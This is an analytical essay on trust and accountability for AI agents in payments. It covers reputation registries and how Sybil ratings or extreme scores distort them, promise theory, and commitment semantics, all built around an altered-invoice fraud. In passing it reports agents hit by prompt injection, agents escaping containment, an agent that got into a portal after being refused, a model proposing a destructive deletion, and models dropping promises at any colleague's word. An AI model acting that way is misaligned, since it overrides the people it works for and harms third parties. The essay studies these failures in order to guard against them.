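| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

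Xiong and colleagues flagged Sybils by tracing each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then grouping reviewers with a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, because unrelated people can get their first coins from the same place. But accounts in the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

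The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent with the owner's registered account, but the owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. At the median prices, faking the 240 flawless cases that the early payment requires would cost about 65 cents on Base and 13 dollars on Ethereum.

A cheat can often distort an agent's score with very few ratings. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce it to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack, but one extra top rating would still lift the typical agent's average to 90. The beta formula limits each rating's influence by counting it as one kept or broken undertaking, but it provides no way to check whether the undertaking existed.

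Defenders of ERC-8004 can point out that the standard includes a warning against unfiltered averages. Users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, and other services are meant to work out which reviewers deserve to be counted. Xiong and colleagues reply that a system for judging reviewers does not yet exist. They recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction for each rating, limiting the influence of reviewers with a common funder, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it.

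Requiring a payment raises the cost of cheating less than it seems to, because an operator can pay its own agent and get the money back, minus fees. There has also been little to steal so far. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in total payments, and Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether fake ratings had caused anyone a loss.

### Discarding a bad name

An agent with a bad record can return under a new identity, a tactic engineers call whitewashing. Under the beta formula, an agent that kept one promise and broke five has an expected reliability of 0.25. A new identity raises it to 0.5.

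Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When new names are easy to get, newcomers must accept worse treatment until they have built a record, because otherwise cheats would keep returning as newcomers. Much of this burden falls on honest newcomers. An entry fee would let others trust them sooner, but it would keep out those who could not afford it. Hu and Rong cite the paper for the broader point that even an ideal reputation system needs plenty of honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake.

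A cryptographic signature can prove that the holder of a known key has returned, but not that a newcomer hasn't cheated before under a different key. Attaching the reputation record to the agent's operator works better because a company is harder to replace than a program, though a determined operator can still set up another company.

### Small deals before a large one

A cheat can also build an honest record and then exploit it, which Hu and Rong call "reputation milking". Suppose a seller's agent earns 200 euros on each honest sale, and its operator could make 48,000 euros by taking payment for one large order and delivering nothing. Cheating once brings in as much as 240 honest sales, so an operator that expects to make fewer future sales than that earns more by cheating. A model that gives each agent a fixed type cannot represent this strategy, because incentives do not affect conduct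 in such a model.

Buyers can defend themselves by keeping separate records for small and large deals, or by limiting how fast deals grow. For example, a buyer might cap each order at twice the largest one the agent has delivered. An agent whose first order is for 200 euros would then have to deliver eight orders, worth 51,000 euros in total, before it could receive one for 48,000. This slows a cheat down, but the cheat also earns the normal profit on those eight orders.

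A language model agent can betray trust without planning to. Hu and Rong note that someone can manipulate an agent with a good reputation while it is working, for instance through text it reads. They recommend limiting the damage any one interaction can do, however good the agent's record is.

### A record that outlives the model

A developer can replace the model inside an agent while keeping the agent's name and account, so that its track record describes a system that no longer makes the decisions. Hu and Rong advise firms to reassess trust after new model weights, a change of owner or a security incident, and to treat the period after a major update as probation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version, and evidence of its past behaviour, so that others can see which version produced that behaviour.

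Changes of owner create a similar problem. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell. The registry clears the linked payment account when the token changes owner, but it stores ratings under the agent's identifier, so the buyer acquires a reputation that somebody else earned.

If an agent's record restarts from zero after every update, an agent that makes ten payments a week needs 24 weeks to reach 240, and its developer may have replaced the model again by then. A firm could compromise by counting each old case as half a case, so that 480 flawless payments under the old model count as 240. The record alone doesn't justify choosing a half over a tenth, but running both versions on the same test invoices would help the firm justify a figure.

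### Scores that outsiders can recompute

If each platform calculates scores in its own way, outsiders cannot check or compare them. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method for combining reputation data from many sources, makes every input and weight public so that anyone can recompute the result. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another draft, defines a trust score between 0 and 1 that an issuing authority certifies for a particular moment. The draft keeps this score separate from identity verification, so an agent can score highly for its behaviour even if nobody has cryptographically verified its identity.

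*From Specification to Deployment* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a registry that Kroehl's own company in Zurich has run since March 2026. The registry calculates each agent's trust score from endorsements by others and penalizes agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of business. It also keeps an operator's violations on record when the operator registers a new agent. A later version of the paper, *Trust Without Trusting*, adds a check that outsiders can repeat.

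Despite that title, what outsiders can recompute is not an agent's trust score, which still comes from the registry. The check concerns the parties that rely on the registry, and it is meant to provide evidence that whoever controls admission to a network has followed its own published rules. Anyone can download the data, confirm that they match a fingerprint stored on a blockchain, and test five conditions. For the production version, these are:

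- 31 days have passed without a veto from a qualified party.
- At least 101 relying parties have passed the registry's Sybil filter.
- Those parties form at least four independent clusters.
- No single party has more than 10% of the total weight.
- No cluster has more than 33% of it.

The check finds the clusters by comparing each party's endorsers and grouping parties whose endorsers overlap by more than 0.8. Endorsements are harder to fake than a party's own description of itself. But if overlap is measured in the usual way, as the number of shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers, two fake parties with ten endorsers each could share eight, score only 0.67, and count as independent.

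Kroehl's evaluation shows that the system runs and that other programs can reproduce some of its results. Recomputing a result can expose a false calculation but not a false endorsement already in the data. The registry held only dozens of agents, and Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the Sybil defences against a large attack. The production version of the five-condition check was not yet in force, and an independent security audit was still to come. Kroehl does not measure whether higher-scoring agents behave better, which is what a firm would most want to know before relying on one.

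### Reputation among other grounds for reliance

Hu and Rong compare six grounds, including reputation, on which one agent or its principal might rely on another. They support the comparison with argument rather than experiments. Applying it to the altered-invoice fraud shows that the six grounds can fail in different ways.

| Ground | What the other party relies on | In the altered-invoice fraud |
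|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, often signed by a third party | The credential may be genuine, but it covers the agent and not the account |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked the description |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | It can prove that the agent paid the account on the invoice |
| Stake | Money that somebody forfeits if the agent misbehaves | The agent may have broken no rule, and the money has already gone |
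| Reputation | The agent's record and other people's ratings | The record comes from genuine invoices |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | The limit works if it names the right account |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. For high-impact actions they favour proof and stake, with strict limits on what the agent can do. They would use reputation to rank agents that already qualify, or to decide how often to run extra checks, but never to waive a basic safeguard. On this view, the payments agent would still need an account check on a 48,000-euro invoice even after 10,000 correct payments.

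Reputation still has advantages that the other grounds lack. It can cover qualities that no program can verify, such as whether an agent's advice was useful, and it can reflect recent changes in the agent's behavior. It also gives an operator a reason to behave well, as long as future business is worth more than cheating now. For small, reversible transactions, a decent record may be all a firm needs.

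Even an honest record is useful only if its contributors judge the agent by the same standard. In the ERC-8004 data, Xiong and colleagues found ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars stored in the same field. Counting kept and broken promises avoids this problem, provided someone stated beforehand what the agent was supposed to do.

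## Promises: what an agent says it will do itself

In promise theory, each agent states what it intends to do, and everyone who depends on the agent judges whether it did so. Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 to describe large groups of computers that manage themselves. His first paper on it, from 2005, offered promises as an alternative to logics of obligation, in which an administrator specifies what each computer must do. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) explains that Burgess regards a component as autonomous if it has its own information or can act independently, and regards any cooperation between components as voluntary.

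*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) states the theory's basic claim: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Burgess means this as a limit on what agents can control. The payments agent can promise to send an instruction to the bank by noon. It can also say "the bank will pay by noon", but the bank's own systems determine whether that happens.

"Agent" here covers people, firms, programs and even objects. Bergstra and Burgess count the coloured bands on a resistor as a promise of 500 ohms, give or take 5%. When an object has no intelligence, they imagine an intelligent agent making the promise on its behalf, which fits awkwardly with the basic claim.

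### From intention to promise

Bergstra and Burgess define a promise as an intention that an agent has made known to somebody else. An intention describes a possible action or outcome, and only the agent that holds it knows about it until it becomes a promise. The agents that know about a promise form its scope, which need not include the person it concerns. For example, someone who tells a friend about plans for a surprise party has made a promise that the guest of honour doesn't know about.

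Nobody else can observe the intention behind an agent's promise, so the definition covers both sincere and insincere promises. Bergstra and Burgess distinguish five cases. The agent may firmly intend what it announces, intend it only at that moment, have no intention either way, secretly intend something incompatible, or announce something that everyone can see is false. They call a firm private intention a "commitment", whereas most research on software agents uses that word for something one party owes another.

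*Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) defines intent as a persistent bias in behaviour that appears as a stable pattern over a long period. By this definition, the payments agent intends to pay only listed accounts if it reliably tends to do so, whether or not it is conscious. A language model can also produce the sentence "I will pay only genuine suppliers" without having any such tendency. The sentence would still be a promise, but it would not be a deception, because a deception requires a second, hidden intention that conflicts with the announced one.

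### Commands, impositions, obligations and predictions

Several other things resemble promises, and the theory keeps them apart.

| | Example from the payment case | How it differs from a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The agent tells Anna, "I will send the payment by Friday" | |
| Command | Anna tells the agent, "Send the payment by Friday" | It concerns what somebody else should do, and the speaker claims authority |
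| Imposition | A stranger emails the agent, "Send the payment now" | It tries to get another agent to act, with or without authority |
| Obligation | The goods have arrived, so the firm must pay | It can exist even if nobody has announced an intention |
| Prediction | The agent tells Anna, "The bank will be slow on Monday" | The speaker has no part in making it come true |

*Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2014) classifies a command as one kind of imposition, along with polite requests, ransom demands and emails that ask for a password. An imposition works best when the recipient has already promised to act on requests of that type. Anna's instruction works because somebody set up the agent to follow it. Prompt injection also fits this description, since an outsider imposes an instruction on an agent that accepts too many kinds.

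Bergstra and Burgess also distinguish promises from obligations, which is more controversial because most people think a promise is binding because it creates an obligation. They accept that a promise may create an obligation, but deny that it consists only of that obligation. Their practical argument is that an agent makes all its own promises, so it has the information to notice that two of them conflict and can withdraw one. Obligations come from many sources, such as an employer, a customer and the law, and the agent may be unable to reconcile them.

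Bergstra and Burgess say that promises, unlike obligations, cannot be inconsistent. They qualify this by saying that only the source of the promises can check them for consistency. The qualification is necessary because agents can promise too much, as in Burgess's example of promising 100 seats to 150 passengers.

Bergstra and Burgess also try to translate an ordinary debt into promises. A customer promises to pay for two one-hour sessions within a week of the second one. After the customer has used both, most people would say the customer is obliged to pay. Bergstra and Burgess replace this obligation with three promises by the provider. If the customer pays, the provider will stop asking. If not, the provider will ask again and add a penalty, and will eventually sell the claim to someone who will collect the money.

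This describes what the customer can expect, but not why the provider is entitled to the money. A blackmailer could make the same three promises. Bergstra and Burgess acknowledge that some obligations can't be translated this way, such as a witness's duty to tell the truth in court.

### Offers, acceptances and conditions

Burgess writes an offer as +*b* and an acceptance as −*b*. The letter *b* stands for the body of the promise, which specifies what the agent promises and how much of it. For an exchange between a sender *S* and a receiver *R*, the two promises are

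*S* → *R*: +*b*<sub>S</sub>

*R* → *S*: −*b*<sub>R</sub>

The minus sign marks the receiving side and does not mean refusal. Acceptance has to be a separate promise because the sender cannot promise what the receiver will do. Only when both sides keep their promises can anything pass between them, and if the offer and the acceptance differ, only their overlap can pass:

*b*<sub>S</sub> ∩ *b*<sub>R</sub>.

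Suppose the payments agent offers to send requests to the payment gateway for up to 100,000 euros to any account. The gateway accepts only requests for up to 50,000 euros to accounts in the supplier records, so the overlap is payments of up to 50,000 euros to those accounts. In this notation, a rule enforced outside the model is an acceptance promise by the program that enforces it. Burgess similarly describes machines that serve people, each accepting only the requests its policy allows.

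An imposition is an offer without a matching acceptance. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball to someone who has not agreed to catch it.

Many promises depend on something another agent must supply. Burgess writes "*b*, given *c*" as +*b*|*c*, and adds that this isn't yet a full promise, because the listener also needs information about the condition. Suppose *b* is paying the supplier and *c* is the supplier's account number. The complete set is then

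1. agent → firm: +*b*|*c* (I will pay the supplier, given its account number)
2. supplier → agent: +*c* (I will give you my account number)
3. agent → supplier: −*c* (I will use the number you give me)
4. agent → firm: −*c* (I am relying on the supplier for that number)

The fourth promise is easy to leave out, but without it the firm may not realise that the payment depends on information the agent does not control.

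Two conditional promises can also block each other. If a seller will deliver only after the buyer pays, and the buyer will pay only after the seller delivers, neither acts. Burgess notes that one of them must act first and accept the risk. The same problem arises in Schneider's example of payment before delivery.

For continuous delivery through a chain of *N* intermediaries, Burgess finds that the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with *N*², so doubling the number of intermediaries roughly quadruples the number of promises. He observes that people often choose to trust the chain because checking it would take too much work.

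### The altered invoice as a set of promises

The same notation can describe the payment to the fraudster's account.

| From and to | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier → firm | +goods | Kept |
| Firm → supplier | +48,000 euros, given the goods | Not kept, because the supplier has received nothing |
| Supplier → firm | +200 euros off, given early payment | Condition not met |
| Firm → agent | +authority to pay invoices of up to 50,000 euros | Kept |
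| Agent → firm | +payment to the supplier, given its account number | Not kept, although the agent recorded it as kept |
| Bank → firm | +transfer to the account named, given a valid instruction | Kept |
| Supplier → agent | +account number | Missing, because the number came from the fraudster |
| Agent → firm | −account number | Often missing, because the agent doesn't state what it relied on |

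Only the supplier can promise to accept payment into a particular account, and it never made that crucial promise for this one. The fraudster made the promise in the supplier's name and the agent accepted it, while the bank did what it had promised.

The agent had promised to pay only genuine suppliers, but it could not keep that promise without accurate information from someone else. It could instead have promised not to pay into a new account until the supplier had confirmed the account by phone, on a number the firm already had. The agent could keep this promise whatever the supplier did, because withholding a payment requires nobody else's cooperation.

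Writing out the promises shows, before any money moves, that the firm relies on the account number. It does not help the agent tell a real promise from a forged one, because "supplier → agent: +account number" looks the same whether it came from the supplier or the fraudster. The firm still needs a way to check the source.

### Assessment, trustworthiness and watchfulness

In promise theory, each agent in a promise's scope makes its own assessment of whether the promise was kept, and there is no central judge. Bergstra and Burgess define an assessment as a subjective statement about whether an intention was fulfilled. An agent may make one after careful checks or none at all. In the payment case, the agent regards its promise as kept as soon as the bank accepts the payment. The supplier disagrees when no money arrives, and the firm changes its mind when the supplier writes to complain.

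Bergstra and Burgess say that a promise is kept in absolute terms only if every agent in its scope considers it kept. It is broken only if no reasonable observer could think it has been kept or still might be. Many disputed promises meet neither condition. A firm that uses promises to control its agents therefore has to decide whose assessment counts, and the agent's own would be a poor choice. Burgess also warns that agents are easiest to manipulate during assessment.

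A promise is useful only if the listener has some trust in whoever makes it. Bergstra and Burgess write that "zero trust makes promises worthless," meaning a complete lack of trust, not the network design of the same name. Burgess divides trust into two parts. Trustworthiness is an assessment of how likely an agent is to keep a promise, based on its record and sometimes on what others report. Watchfulness, which he calls kinetic trust or mistrust, is how often the receiver checks. A firm that considers an agent less trustworthy can keep using it but check it more often.

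Burgess gives a formula for the rate of checking *v*:

*v* = √(2(*V*<sub>R</sub> − *V*<sub>S</sub> − risk) / *ρ*).

Here *V*<sub>S</sub> is the receiver's assessment of the promiser, and *V*<sub>R</sub> is the level it compares this with, based on its own efforts. "Risk" is the part of the difference that the receiver decides to tolerate, and *ρ* is a scaling factor. If the remaining difference becomes four times as large, the receiver checks twice as often. If nothing remains, it does not check. The formula comes from an analogy with potential and kinetic energy. Its units are arbitrary, so a firm cannot use it to calculate how many invoices to inspect.

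The formula does show that trust saves work but adds some risk. The firm could tolerate less risk when the payments agent handles large sums or new accounts. But agents can't all check one another perfectly. By a result from signal theory, an observer must look at least twice as often as another agent can act to miss nothing, and agents of equal speed can't all check one another that often.

### The receiver has the last say

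The Downstream Principle holds that the recipient of a promise makes the final decision about the outcome, just as a catcher determines whether a thrown ball is caught. Information and services flow downstream from provider to user, and the user can refuse them, accept only part of them or look elsewhere.

Burgess concludes from this that if a receiver depends on one provider and that provider lets it down, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame". It could have arranged a second provider or planned for failure.

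*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies the principle to agents built on language models. Burgess wrote it in August 2026, after reports of agents escaping their containment and gaining unauthorised access to other systems. He uses "AI agent" to mean the harness, and treats the model and the tools as separate agents. His nine steps follow the familiar agent loop but also assign responsibility.

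1. The harness tells the model's provider, in ordinary language, what it is for, which tools it can use and what outcome it wants. The provider accepts such tasks in return for payment.
2. The harness assesses its current situation and accepts a request from the user. It is responsible for accepting that request and passing it on.
3. The harness sends the desired outcome to the model. The model is now downstream, so it is responsible for accepting the input and responding.
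4. The model returns text and tool instructions, without any memory of earlier exchanges. The harness decides whether to act on them, however inappropriate they are.
5. The tools have already promised to provide their services on demand.
6. The harness sends requests to the tools. Each tool is responsible for allowing or refusing access.
7. The tools return their results, which the harness accepts or rejects according to its own policies.
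8. The harness reassesses the situation and may reply to the user. If a tool has returned false information, the harness is responsible for rejecting it.
9. The harness sends the outcome and its new assessment back to the model, and the loop continues.

This account helps identify where to put checks. At PocketOS, either the harness or Railway's interface could have blocked the deletion that the model proposed. In the altered-invoice case, the harness could check the new account number at step 4, and the gateway could check it at step 6.

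The account is less helpful for deciding who should pay for the damage. Burgess assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the harness in one passage and to the agent's owner in another, and gives the end user "final responsibility" for using the service at all. With a commercial coding agent, one company may have written the harness while another runs it, so these descriptions can refer to different parties.

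### CFEngine

Promise theory grew out of CFEngine, a program for managing computers that Burgess began in 1993. In the 2026 Modern CTO podcast episode *How To Understand & Optimize Agentic AI Workforces with Promise Theory*, he recalls that professors at his university would not accept one standard setup for their computers, and nobody could repair thousands of different machines by hand. So he put an agent on each computer, with a policy describing the state the machine should be in. The agent repaired the machine whenever it drifted from that state.

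CFEngine's repairs have a useful mathematical property. If *f* is the repair, *q* the machine's current state and *q*\* the promised state, then

*f*(*q*) = *q*\* and *f*(*q*\*) = *q*\*.

The first equation means the repair takes the machine to the promised state. The second means repeating the repair changes nothing, which makes *q*\* a fixed point. For example, if the policy allows only the owner to read a certain file, the agent corrects the file's permissions when they are wrong and otherwise leaves them alone, so it can run every few minutes without harm.

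Burgess says that data centres around the world used CFEngine and regards this as proof that autonomous agents can work on a massive scale. It is good evidence that many programs can manage their own machines without a central controller directing every step. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because CFEngine had been running for about ten years before Burgess began to formalise it. Its success also did not depend on anyone trusting agents to choose freely what to do, because operators wrote the policies in a small, precise language and ordinary code carried them out.

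Unlike a CFEngine agent, a payments agent uses a model that interprets instructions in ordinary language and may respond differently each time it is given the same instruction. It also depends on records and organisations outside its control, whereas a CFEngine agent can inspect most of what it promises on its own machine. The firm could still use a fixed point by defining the promised state as "invoice 317 is paid". An agent that found the invoice already marked as paid would then do nothing, which would prevent duplicate payments. But the invoice would also be marked as paid if the money had gone to a fraudster, and running the agent again would not recover the money.

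### Whether promises can control an agent

Promises can help control agents partly because an agent often has more information about its own state than anyone who gives it orders. A supplier's agent that can see the stock level can promise a realistic delivery date, while a buyer may demand a date without knowing whether the supplier can meet it. Other agents can also plan around a published promise and check later whether it was kept.

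None of this shows that declaring promises makes a language model agent behave better. Tony Davis of A&I Solutions says on Modern CTO that his company's agents began to behave "completely differently" within a day after he introduced promise theory. A&I sponsored the episode and sells a monitoring product based on the theory. Davis judged the change from his own agents' logs. He also says that a separate program called the critic grades every interaction between an agent and a customer, and that agents are punished for breaking their promises. Either measure could have caused the change, so his claim remains unverified. Experiments on whether models keep their promises provide better evidence.

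A promise does not constrain an agent by itself. The payments agent can promise to pay only listed accounts and then pay an unlisted one. Burgess acknowledges that a promise is "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation". In the paper on legal responsibility, he argues that commands do not guarantee anything either, because the recipient may be unable or unwilling to comply. Even the authority of law depends on people's willingness to follow it.

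The reply works against the idea that giving an order is enough, but not against a gateway that holds the only bank credentials, because that gateway can block a payment without the agent's cooperation. Promise theory can describe this arrangement, but control then comes from the gateway's promise about what it will accept. The gateway would still block the payment if the agent's promise about what it will send were missing or false.

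Burgess recommends safeguards beyond agents' goodwill: limiting their capabilities and perhaps their speed, building in a way for them to shut themselves down, and using fixed-point outcomes where safety is critical. He even calls policy that people impose on machines "the natural choice", though he warns that more sophisticated agents may not comply with it.

A different worry about the Downstream Principle is that it seems to blame people for relying on others. A public website is downstream of any agent that sends it requests. Under a strict reading, the Medicare statistics portal would be responsible when OpenAI's agent got in after being refused, much as if a homeowner were responsible for a burglary because the lock was weak.

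Burgess's April paper separates causal responsibility, which concerns an agent's freedom to choose what to rely on, from moral responsibility, which people assess through norms and law. His August paper adds that negligence on either side can shift the blame and that the harness must resolve any problems involving third parties. He leaves it to each society to decide how to do justice.

With that distinction, the principle is sensible in the payment case. The firm could have confirmed the new account before relying on it, while the supplier had no say in which account the agent used, so the firm was causally responsible, although the fraudster is morally to blame. The principle is harder to defend when the receiver has no real alternative. Burgess says that such a receiver has given up its independence and should still have allowed for failure, but a small company with only one possible provider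 may never have had that independence. The August paper also moves too quickly from causes to blame when it warns that any attempt to hold providers responsible will end in frustration and conflict. Courts often hold providers responsible because providers can prevent a fault more cheaply than their customers can.

Promises also seem to require that both sides mean the same thing by the same words. The agent may take "genuine supplier" to mean a company whose invoice matches a delivery, while the firm means that the money must reach that company. In the April paper, Burgess says that agents should expect some misunderstanding and make extra promises to deal with it. Even two agents that use the same language model may understand a message differently, because each works in its own context.

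He describes a trade-off between small and large languages. A small set of fixed terms can be precise only if both sides have agreed on what the terms mean, and it cannot express much. A large language lets agents explain themselves, but each further sentence can introduce new ambiguities. For payments, the small language is the better choice. The promise "I will pay only into accounts that have been in the supplier record for at least 14 days" avoids the arguments that "I will pay only genuine suppliers" would allow, and ordinary code can check it before each payment.

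## Commitments owed to someone

A supplier that ships goods before payment needs somebody to owe it the money, not just an announcement of what the payments agent intends to do. Researchers on software agents describe such a debt as a social commitment, in which one party owes another a stated action under stated conditions.

### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to make *p* true. *G* is the context group, whose rules apply to both and which settles their disputes. Singh left out time for simplicity. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, attach a period to what the debtor owes. A firm might have to pay at some point within 30 days, or keep a price unchanged for all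 30. They also allow commitments that bind only once a condition comes true.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, draw on Singh's definition and on Fornara and Colombetti's *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (2004) for a version with six parts:

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩.

Suppose the payments agent tells a supplier, "We will pay 48,000 euros within 30 days of receiving the goods."

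| Symbol | Part | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Debtor | The payments agent, acting for the firm |
| *y* | Creditor | The supplier |
| *φ* | Condition | The goods have arrived |
| *α* | Action | Paying the supplier 48,000 euros |
| *ρ* | Release | The supplier gives up its claim |
| *δ* | Time | Within 30 days of delivery |

The agent is the debtor only in the model. In law the firm owes the money, because the agent has no legal personality.

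### Debts, promises and plans

The same sentence would also be a promise in Burgess's sense, since it makes an intention known, but such a promise creates no debt. If the agent withdrew it, the supplier would learn something about the agent's reliability and could look for another customer. If the agent had made a commitment, the supplier would also have a claim to the money.

The two theories also differ on how to judge the outcome. In promise theory, each party judges for itself whether a promise was kept. Singh requires the parties to judge a commitment by what happened in the world, regardless of what any agent believes. In the altered-invoice fraud, the commitment is therefore unfulfilled, even though the agent has recorded its promise as kept.

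In artificial intelligence, an older meaning of "commitment" is an agent's persistence in its own plan. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls this psychological commitment and notes that planning researchers in the 1970s tried to minimise it so that a program could keep its options open. A payments agent that retries after a bank error is persistent, but its persistence gives nobody a claim to payment. Conversely, the firm still owes the supplier even if the agent has lost the invoice from its memory and has no plan to pay.

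A commitment can therefore exist without any particular state of mind. In Singh's example, a professor offers a student a job by letter. The professor becomes committed when mailing the letter, before the student has read it, and anyone who has the letter can prove the commitment. This is convenient for agents built on language models, because the parties need to establish only what the agent sent, not whether it intended anything.

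### From creation to release

A commitment changes state as events occur and as the parties use their powers over it.

| Change | What brings it about | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Created as a conditional commitment | The debtor makes it | The agent sends the supplier its payment terms |
| Becomes active | The condition comes true | The goods arrive |
| Expires | The condition can no longer come true | The supplier closes down without delivering |
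| Fulfilled | The action takes place in time | The supplier receives the money on day 20 |
| Violated | Time runs out | Day 30 passes without payment |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | The agent says that the firm will not pay |
| Released | The creditor or the context frees the debtor | The supplier waives the debt |
| Delegated | Another debtor takes over | The firm's parent company takes on the debt |
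| Assigned | The creditor transfers its claim | The supplier sells the invoice to a finance company |

Only the debtor can create the commitment. If the supplier asks for payment in 14 days instead of 30, the request creates what Fornara and Colombetti call a precommitment. The agent can accept or reject it, and it lapses if the agent does neither in time.

Researchers disagree about whether and when a debtor may cancel a commitment. Singh lets the debtor cancel within the rules of the context, since never allowing withdrawal would be too rigid. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor end an existing commitment. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2011) lets the debtor cancel before the condition comes true, but counts later cancellation as a violation. Under this rule the firm could withdraw until the goods arrived, which would be hard on a supplier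 that had already made them to order. The context can set a stricter rule, such as requiring compensation for late withdrawal.

Release ends a commitment without any breach, so it matters who can grant it. If the payments agent could release itself, it could escape the debt whenever payment became inconvenient, and the supplier would have only a statement of the agent's current plan. The creditor can safely hold the power of release because it bears the loss.

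Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, stress that rank does not give someone the power to cancel an agent's promise. When an agent has promised Alice something, a junior colleague she has authorised can cancel the promise, but her manager cannot do so merely by being senior. Wei and colleagues found that some language models drop a promise when any colleague tells them to.

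In the payment case, Anna has authority over the agent, but only the supplier can release the firm from its commitment to pay by day 30. If Anna orders the agent not to pay, it should obey her, but the firm is still committed. If day 30 then passes without payment, the firm has broken its commitment even though the agent followed its instructions. A colleague's remark that the supplier is happy to wait is only evidence of a release, so the agent should ask the supplier.

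Wei and colleagues also allow the agent's operator to set a policy for who else may release a promise. This works within one company, but between two companies it would let the debtor's side authorize its own release. The policy then has to come from a context that both companies accept, such as their contract.

A creditor's powers to assign or release a commitment are worth money, so a fraudster has reason to impersonate the creditor. A letter saying that the supplier has sold its invoice to a finance company would direct the firm's payment to a new account, just as an altered invoice would. The agent must authenticate an assignment or a release before acting on it.

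Delegation can hurt the creditor too. Singh's 1999 definition lets the new debtor or the context transfer a commitment, while *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) lets the existing debtor do so. Neither definition requires the creditor's consent, so a firm could pass its debts to a company with no money unless the context adds that requirement.

A party can also take responsibility for someone else's commitment without creating it. In his lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), Singh describes a seller who commits that, once the buyer pays, a shipper will commit to delivering the goods to the buyer. The seller must then persuade the shipper to make that commitment. This is consistent with Burgess's principle that nobody can promise on another's behalf.

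### Any path that leaves no debt unmet

A protocol sets out how agents may deal with each other. Designers usually write it as a list of permitted message sequences. In NetBill, a system for selling goods online, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, the merchant delivers the goods in encrypted form, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the decryption key. This sequence doesn't allow a merchant to send the goods first, as software companies do with trial versions.

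Yolum and Singh instead define each message by the commitments it creates or ends. A run of the protocol is complete when no unconditional commitment remains open, and the agents may take any path to that state. Yolum and Singh show how a purchase can begin with delivery of the goods.

1. The merchant sends the goods unasked. This creates a conditional commitment to send a receipt if the customer pays.
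2. The customer pays. The condition now holds, so the merchant owes the receipt.
3. The merchant sends the receipt. Neither side owes anything, and the run is complete.

The main advantage Yolum and Singh claim is flexibility, because agents can skip steps they don't need and find another route when something unexpected happens. They gave a planning program a target in which the merchant had sent some software and the customer owed the price. The program found two routes, one that began with a quote and one in which the customer accepted without waiting for a quote. They add that many fixed protocols guard against cheating at every step, which slows down parties that already trust each other.

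Commitments also make the state of a deal visible to outsiders. Suppose the merchant sends a quote, the customer accepts, and then nothing happens. Anyone who sees those two messages can work out, without inspecting either agent's code, that the merchant owes the goods and that the customer will owe payment once the goods arrive.

This flexibility requires agents that can reason about what each message does. For simpler programs, engineers can convert the commitments into a fixed table of states and messages. Singh notes that this conversion gives up the flexibility, and that the table may be too large to write by hand.

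A complete run can still leave one side worse off. If the customer in the example had kept the goods and never paid, the run would have been complete after step 1, because the customer had not committed to paying. In NetBill the merchant would lose little, since the goods are useless without the key, but a merchant that had sent furniture would have lost it even though nobody had broken a commitment.

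### Who notices a breach, and who acts on it

Yolum and Singh say they do not investigate whether agents comply. A commitment still open at the end of a run is evidence against its debtor, but Schneider's analysis implies that nobody can prove a breach without a deadline. Fornara and Colombetti's time limits determine when an unmet commitment becomes a violation.

The system also needs a way to check whether the debtor has done what it owes. In Fornara and Colombetti's design, a component called a notifier permanently marks what the debtor owes as true or false. If the firm connected the notifier to the bank's "payment accepted" message, the notifier would mark the commitment fulfilled as soon as the fraudster's account received the money. The supplier would still have a valid claim, but the permanent record would contradict it. Connecting the notifier to the supplier's accounts would avoid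 this error, but the firm would have to trust the supplier's records.

Singh leaves sanctions to the context. In his example, eBay might penalise a seller who fails to ship. His definition includes a role for an enforcer, but one may not exist. Two agents that meet on the open internet can create a commitment even if no marketplace or court has authority over both, but the creditor may then have nowhere to complain.

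Defenders of commitments can answer that every enforcer needs a standard of who owed what to whom, and that commitments provide one. The objection would then apply to missing institutions rather than to the idea of a commitment. This reply is fair, but defenders who make it concede that a commitment alone will not stop a debtor who expects to get away with a breach. Deposits and escrow are meant to fill that gap by putting money at risk beforehand.

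### Words that create a debt

Making a commitment can be a consequential action even if no money moves. Singh observes that a debtor can create or cancel a commitment just by saying the right thing in the right circumstances, but usually cannot fulfil one that way. An agent without access to the payment system may therefore be able to put its firm in debt through an ordinary "send" tool.

Suppose the payments agent emails four suppliers to accept offers of 40,000 euros each. The firm may now owe 160,000 euros, although the payment gateway has received no requests. The gateway's limit of 50,000 euros per payment does not prevent these debts, and blocking the payments later would put the firm in breach. An agent acting for a creditor can do similar damage by waiving a customer's debt.

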